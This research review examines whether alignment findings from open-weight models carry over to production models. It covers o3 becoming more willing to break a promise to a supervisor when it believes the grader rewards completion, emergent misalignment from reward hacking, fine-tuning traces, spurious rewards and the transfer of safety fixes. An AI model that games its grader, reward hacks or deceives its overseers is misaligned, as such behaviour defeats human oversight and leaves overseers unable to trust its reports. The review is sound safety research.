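The team solved this by changing the model's beliefs about its grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a checkpoint on synthetic documents implying that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned another copy on documents implying the reverse. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

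| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards completion | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, so chance can't explain the change. Before the fine-tuning on documents, though, the early model broke its promise much more often than either figure in the table shows. Højmark and colleagues suspect that documents about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of who was said to prefer it.

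In their coding experiments, they used documents to teach the model that different parties preferred different styles, such as for-loops or list comprehensions, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. As training went on, the model more often chose the grader's preferred style over that of users or developers. In the control, where the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, its choices changed comparatively little. So reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not just to the documents in general.

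The team checked its method on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, testing both the original model and a version that other people had trained to cheat on tests. Because the weights are open, anyone with enough hardware can run a similar experiment. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. But that larger shift followed deliberate training in cheating, whereas the tendency in o3 grew during ordinary capabilities training.

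In the fully open OLMo-3, the final stage of reinforcement learning barely changed the effects of steering. This may be weak evidence that such training has little effect on a model's character, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not measure sensitivity to graders, and OLMo-3's reinforcement learning was probably much less extensive than o3's. Running the contrasting-documents test on OLMo-3's checkpoints would show whether the tendency also appears in a smaller open training run.

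**Cheating and broader misalignment.** Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's production coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Researchers have also repeated this finding on open models.

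Outsiders didn't have the environments or Claude's weights, so *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two OLMo-3 models and two gpt-oss models. The team gave the models programming problems in an environment deliberately made vulnerable to three cheats. In one version, the prompt described the cheats but asked the model not to use them. In another, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents about the cheats, and the prompt didn't mention them. They also combined the two versions by accident.

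The table shows average misalignment scores across six tests, for the runs that Golechha and colleagues list in each version.

| Model | Cheats described in prompt | Synthetic documents | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 4.0% and 4.3% | 12.8% and 10.0% | 10.1% and 14.8% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 6.4% | 6.3% and 5.7% | 5.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.1% | Did not learn to cheat | 2.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Minimal increase | Did not learn to cheat | Score fell |

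Most models learned to cheat, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent and came largely from one test, Frame Colleague. In the first OLMo-3 7B run with synthetic documents, the model failed this test 65% of the time, which contributed about 10.8 of the 12.8 points in its average across six tests. OLMo-3 7B also became slightly more misaligned when the team trained it with the cheats disabled, so cheating may not explain its whole score.

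Training on the synthetic documents increased misalignment in OLMo-3 32B and gpt-oss-120b before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had seen no such increase in its own models.

This replication partly supports Anthropic's finding but can't show how far it applies. Golechha and colleagues changed the model, the environments and some of the grading at once, because they didn't know exactly what Anthropic had used and because they wanted to remove false positives. Any of these changes could explain the weaker result. Unlike Anthropic's models, theirs can be downloaded, along with the synthetic documents and the vulnerable environments, so other researchers can try to find out which change matters.

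The content of the training environments may also matter. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that what it calls biased reasoning has decreased over successive production models. It hypothesizes that updated reinforcement learning and alignment environments caused the decrease. If that is right, more reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model worse, and two models trained for equally long could generalize differently.

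### Character training, agents and safeguards

**Character training** gives a model a stable personality by changing its weights instead of its prompt. Claude's character is an important part of the product, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, describes such training as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026. Nobody has published a good comparison of how a model generalizes with and without character training.

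Indirect evidence suggests that character training could affect how well persona vectors work. In *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, researchers extracted trait vectors while prompting the model to play different characters. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness depended on the character, and this affected how well the vectors worked for steering and monitoring. If training a character into the weights has a similar effect, a vector extracted from a model's default assistant persona might work less well after further character training.

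The OLMo-3 results are more reassuring, since vectors from early pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. But they only show that vectors can still work after one developer's post-training. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their map of traits in two open models would hold after fine-tuning or apply to other models.

**Tools and agents** create situations that short questions don't. The original persona vector experiments scored single answers to questions, while a production agent might spend hours using a computer, with many chances to run into an obstacle and look for a way around it. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment as severe as what the company later found when it assessed the cybersecurity incidents. It has since added tests such as a hacking exercise that the model can solve only by going beyond the targets it has permission to attack.

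Those audits examined production models, so their failure isn't specific to open models. It suggests that the type of task can matter as much as the choice of model. An experimenter could learn more about agents by giving an open model tools and a long task than by asking Claude a few short questions. For example, one such experiment found that Qwen students were willing to cheat at chess after training on number lists.

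Safeguards around a production model mainly affect what outsiders observe, not what the model has learned. When Anthropic's classifiers flag certain requests to Claude Fable 5, such as dangerous ones about biology or cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. A researcher who measured harmful compliance through the product could therefore be measuring the combined behavior of the classifiers and both models.

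Hidden safeguards would make such measurements even harder to interpret. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic initially planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier models without telling the user. Possible methods included modifying prompts and applying steering vectors. After heavy criticism, Anthropic reversed this within 48 hours. A researcher running downloaded weights can be fairly sure that no one is secretly modifying the prompts or steering the model.

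### Traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves behind

Many generalization experiments fine-tune a model on thousands of very similar examples, such as insecure code or number lists. Production training is much more varied. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues showed that such narrow training can make a model's internals unusually easy to interpret.

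They compared each fine-tuned model with the original on 10,000 samples of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions *j*, they calculated the average difference in activations at the middle layer:

*δ*ⱼ = average over samples of [*h*ⱼ(fine-tuned) − *h*ⱼ(original)]

Researchers could often tell from these averages what the model had trained on, though the averages should have contained little information about this if fine-tuning had affected the model only on relevant text. In a Qwen2.5-7B student that had learned a preference for cats from number lists, the difference corresponded to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding a multiple of it while the model wrote a joke about a barista and a physicist led the model to include a "cozy cat coffee".

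Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They included models with emergent misalignment and models trained to believe false facts about baking cakes. The researchers asked GPT-5 to identify what each model had been fine-tuned on. When GPT-5 had the activation results, it identified the general subject more than twice as well as when it could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better.

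These traces are a problem for auditing research. If a new method finds the hidden objective in 9 of 10 specially trained models, it may have succeeded because narrow fine-tuning left a strong signal even on unrelated text. A production model that acquired a bad objective gradually, from varied data, might have no such signal, and the same method could miss the objective.

The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. When they removed a trace, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly eliminated the traces, but sometimes kept the model from fully learning what the researchers wanted to teach it. They could not rule out other artifacts.

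The behavior is real despite this result. The cat-loving student does name cats more often, and a model fine-tuned on insecure code does give disturbing answers. Businesses often do narrow fine-tuning too, adapting a model to one task with a small dataset, and the experiments may be quite realistic for those models. The risk of a wrong conclusion is greater when researchers use a narrowly fine-tuned model to infer what months of broad training would do to Claude or Gemini.

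### Effects that belong to one model family

A finding that holds for one open model may not hold for others. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems, assigning rewards at random regardless of whether its answers were correct. Its score on a standard set of math problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. The same random rewards often produced no improvement in Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

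The researchers' explanation involves a detail of the training algorithm, called GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an "advantage" *A*, which is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. Let *r* be a token's new probability divided by its old one. Leaving out a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, training maximizes the average over tokens of

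min(*rA*, clip(*r*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)·*A*)

The clip function limits how far one update can move a probability. Once *r* rises above 1 + *ε* for a rewarded token, or falls below 1 − *ε* for a penalized one, moving it further doesn't improve the training objective.

If *ε* is 0.2, a token with an old probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12 and the lower limit at 0.08. A token with an old probability of 0.9 reaches the lower limit at 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes should cancel on average. But for the likelier token, clipping removes some downward pushes and no upward ones, so the net effect is upward. Training with random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

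Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math worked through problems by writing Python-like code, without running it, in 65% of its answers. The training raised this to over 90%. The model's answers are more often correct when it writes code, so its score improved too. The training has nothing useful to strengthen in a model without a helpful habit like this.

Other researchers dispute this account. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had probably seen the benchmark problems in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains to memorized answers, and traces them to particular layers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasizes that clipping makes the model's choices less varied, and its training problems don't appear in Qwen2.5-Math's listed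 sources. These explanations could all be partly right. In each, the large gain depends on something Qwen had already learned, not on the random rewards teaching it mathematics.

This matters for generalization research because so much of it uses Qwen. The result concerns a specialized math model, so it doesn't directly cast doubt on persona vectors. But subliminal learning is also much stronger in Qwen than in some other model families, and it has almost no effect in Ministral under the same settings. Minder and colleagues included only one subliminal learning model because Qwen2.5-7B was the only open model that reliably acquired the preference they needed.

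Testing a second or third model family can catch such quirks, but it can't guarantee that a result holds for Claude, which is in effect another family with its own training data and tendencies. Claude could also have quirks that no open model shares, and experiments on open models would miss those no matter how many families they covered.

### How far fixes carry over to larger models

The best evidence that findings on small models can carry over to larger ones comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. Claude Opus 4.8 agents searched for ways to fix ten problems in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers then applied a leading method for each problem to a larger model.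 In every case, the larger model improved on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

These fixes are training recipes, not finished weights or vectors, so the researchers had to train each larger model with the recipe. Anthropic's full report (2026) names the pairs of models.

| Smaller model | Larger model | Size ratio | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | Prompt injection, sycophancy, reward hacking |
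| Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 | Deception |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 | Hallucination |
| Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 | Power seeking |
| Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 | Privacy violations |
| Phi 3.8B | OLMo 7B | 1.8 | Jailbreaks |
| OLMo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 | Concealing uncertainty, social bias |

Four of the ten fixes also moved between model families, including the one with the largest jump in size, from Meta's Llama to Microsoft's Phi. This makes the result more impressive than one from a test of scale alone, and is some evidence that the agents weren't just exploiting quirks specific to one family.

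But the largest model in these transfer tests has only 14 billion parameters, about 4.7 times as many as the 3-billion-parameter starting model. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, but the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, about 48 times as many as the largest model tested. The tests are therefore a long way from showing that a fix will work at the scale of a large production system. The agents also succeeded on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, but they searched for new fixes on those models directly. This shows that the search process works on larger models, but it doesn't show whether fixes found on small models work on them too.

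Whether a method transfers may depend as much on the breadth of the tests as on the size of the models. When the agents tried to improve only one benchmark for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that a model reads), their best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score. On one related benchmark, the same method widened the gap by 11.9%, and on another it closed only 2.0%. In the main experiments, the agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. That breadth could help explain why these fixes transferred while the earlier weak-to-strong method, which the agents had developed on a single dataset of chat preferences, failed on Sonnet 4. The much larger jump to a production model is another possible explanation.

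The fixes also lowered scores for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A company would probably not accept a drop that large in a product. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced general ability, but their tests could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points.

Chen and colleagues also worked with a production-grade model, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't gone through most of its alignment training. This was unusual for the fellows program, since Anthropic had said in April that all fellows' projects used open-weight models. Claude Sonnet 5, a somewhat weaker model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000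 times more efficient than its production procedure. If that compares numbers of examples, the production procedure uses around 36 million.

Like the runs on GLM and Qwen2.5-72B, this experiment was a new search, not a transfer from a small model. Still, it suggests that similar methods can help at both scales, since the agents working on open models also relied mostly on small datasets and simple training. The comparison with the released model somewhat favors Sonnet 5, because Sonnet 5 chose the winning data using the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that made o3 more responsive to its grader.
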